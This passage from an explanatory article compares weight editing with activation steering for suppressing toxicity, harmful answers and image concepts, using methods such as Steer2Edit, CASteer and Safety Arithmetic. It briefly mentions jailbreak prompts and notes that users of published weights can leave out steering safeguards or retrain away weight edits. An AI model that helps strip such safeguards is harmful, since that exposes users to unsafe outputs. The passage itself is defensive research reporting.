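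Toxification Reversal runs the model twice, once to find a toxic direction in the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and once to steer away from it. It scored about one point higher than ProFS, whose own score varied by almost that much between runs, so there was no measurable difference here between editing weights and steering activations. DExperts reduced toxicity much further but made the text less fluent. A smaller α, which controls the strength of its steering, would have given up some of the reduction for better fluency. The table has only one setting per method and doesn't include negation.

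### Aiming at the right components

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, report a larger advantage for weight edits. Their method turns a steering vector v, which now represents something the model should do more, into a separate edit for each attention head and each feed-forward neuron. If v has length 1 and W holds the component's output weights, their edit simplifies to

W_new = (I + c vvᵀ)W

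Setting c = −1 gives the earlier projection. Each component gets its own c, which depends on the cosine between v and the component's average output. The method amplifies the v-part of components whose average output points towards v, shrinks it in those whose average output points away from v, and leaves components with a cosine near zero unchanged.

They compared Steer2Edit with three kinds of activation steering on the same models and tasks. In one task, two chat models with about 7 billion weights each had to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). At equal accuracy on unrelated questions in mathematics, programming and common sense, Steer2Edit outperformed the best steering method by 17.2% on average, though one steering method roughly matched it on one of the chat models, Mistral-7B. Its advantage was 9.8% on a test of truthfulness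 and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning.

This is weaker evidence for editing weights than it seems, because multiplying each component's output by I + c vvᵀ during generation would produce exactly the same text. The advantage must come from treating the components differently, which most steering methods don't do. Sun and colleagues found that the edits for refusals and truthfulness involved a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required changes to feed-forward neurons across many layers. The two methods that steered at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning.

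Converting a poor steering vector into weights doesn't improve it either, and makes its faults permanent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector can work on some inputs and fail or even have the opposite effect on others.

### Steering an image generator

For image generators, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, steer the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. They generate images from pairs of prompts such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". The average difference between the outputs, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector s. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 they calculate one for every layer and denoising step. During generation, each patch of the picture has its own output o, which the method changes to

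o − β(s·o)s, but only if s·o is positive

The method uses β = 2, which reverses the concept's component instead of removing it, so an amount of 0.4 becomes −0.4 and the length of o stays the same. Without the condition, the method would also turn −0.4 into 0.4, which could add the concept to a patch that didn't have it.

On the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 121 after ESD-u, 12 after CASteer without the condition, and 7 with it. On a standard measure of image quality for ordinary pictures, where lower is better, the original model scored 14.0, ESD-u 15.1 and CASteer 13.0. Erasing Van Gogh's style was harder, as GPT-4o still recognised it in 25% of the images generated from prompts requesting it, down from 95%. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising other artists' styles also fell, from 95% to 86%.

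These results come from the researchers who developed CASteer, and their main comparisons leave out negation. CASteer may also be weaker than negation when someone supplies a half-finished picture and no prompt, because the cross-attention layers may then carry little information about the concept for CASteer to subtract. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a negated model rarely completed such pictures with the erased concept.

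Part of CASteer can be done by editing weights instead of steering activations. For two newer generators, SDXL and SANA, Gaintseva and colleagues use the same steering vector s at every denoising step. They can therefore multiply the last matrix of each cross-attention block by I − ssᵀ and generate images at the original speed. This removes the condition on when to steer, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that condition made only a small difference.

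### Removing harm from the weights, then steering

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) edited both weights and activations to stop chat models from answering harmful requests. They fine-tuned a model on harmful questions with harmful answers to get a task vector, kept the 10% of its entries with the largest absolute values, and subtracted a multiple of these from the weights. Then they made a steering vector from about 30 questions, each with a safe and a harmful answer. They added this vector to every token's activations at every layer and rescaled the results to the activations' original length. They call the framework training-free, although the task vector requires fine-tuning.

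The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4. The figures are averages over four of the five test sets. The fifth supplied the questions for both vectors, so it isn't an independent test.

| Edit | Llama 2 chat | Mistral | WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 56.1 | 74.1 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 24.1 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Largest 10% of entries subtracted | 13.2 | 42.7 | 51.2 |
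| Activation steering alone | 16.6 | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Largest 10% subtracted, then steering | 7.3 | 29.3 | 33.8 |

Plain negation did nothing for the two chat models, but Hazra and colleagues did not search for good settings, and a different λ might have changed this result. On WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, plain negation worked as well as the trimmed version.

Trimmed negation and steering were about equally effective on the chat models, and combining them worked better than either alone. On WizardMath, steering did not lower the rate by itself, but it lowered it from 51.2% to 33.8% after the weights were edited. Adding the separate effects of the two stages does not predict their combined effect.

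The side effects were mild. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 fell from 46.9% to 45.6% and Mistral from 62.0% to 60.1%. Hazra and colleagues describe this as no degradation, which slightly understates the drop. The weight edit alone gave almost the same MMLU scores as both stages together, so steering seems to have added very little to the drop. Llama 2 also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, with the rate falling from 17.8% to 8.7%.

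### Cost, access and control

The practical differences are clearer than the differences in effectiveness, and most of them follow from how the methods work:

| | Negation | Projection into weights | Activation steering | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work during generation | None | None | A few vector operations, or a second run of the model | One or two more models |
| Access needed | Weights | Weights and activations | Activations in every run | Output probabilities |
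| Data in these experiments | A fine-tuning set | 50 to 500 pairs | 30 to 210 pairs | One or two fine-tuning sets |
| How to undo it | Add the vector back | Restore what it deleted | Switch it off | Switch it off |

The data requirements overlap more than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues trained useful helper models for DExperts on about 650 comments each, in around three minutes. Pham and colleagues needed 30 pictures to make a task vector for an image concept.

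Steering can be awkward to run even when it takes little compute. Sun and colleagues point out that the software that companies use to speed up generation is normally built for a fixed sequence of calculations, which steering interrupts. An edited model runs on the same software as the original.

Undoing a projection is harder than adding a task vector back. The matrix (I − vvᵀ)W no longer contains the part of W that produced output along v, so the developer can't restore W from v alone and also needs a copy of the original weights or of the deleted part, vᵀW.

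Steering and DExperts are easier to adjust than edited weights. A company could set a high strength for a school and a low one for a novelist writing an abusive character, and change either setting between requests. With edited weights, it would have to keep a separate version of the model, or at least a separate LoRA, for each setting.

That flexibility doesn't help a developer who publishes the weights, because a steering vector or an anti-expert is a separate safeguard that users can leave out. A weight edit stays in effect unless users train or edit the model.
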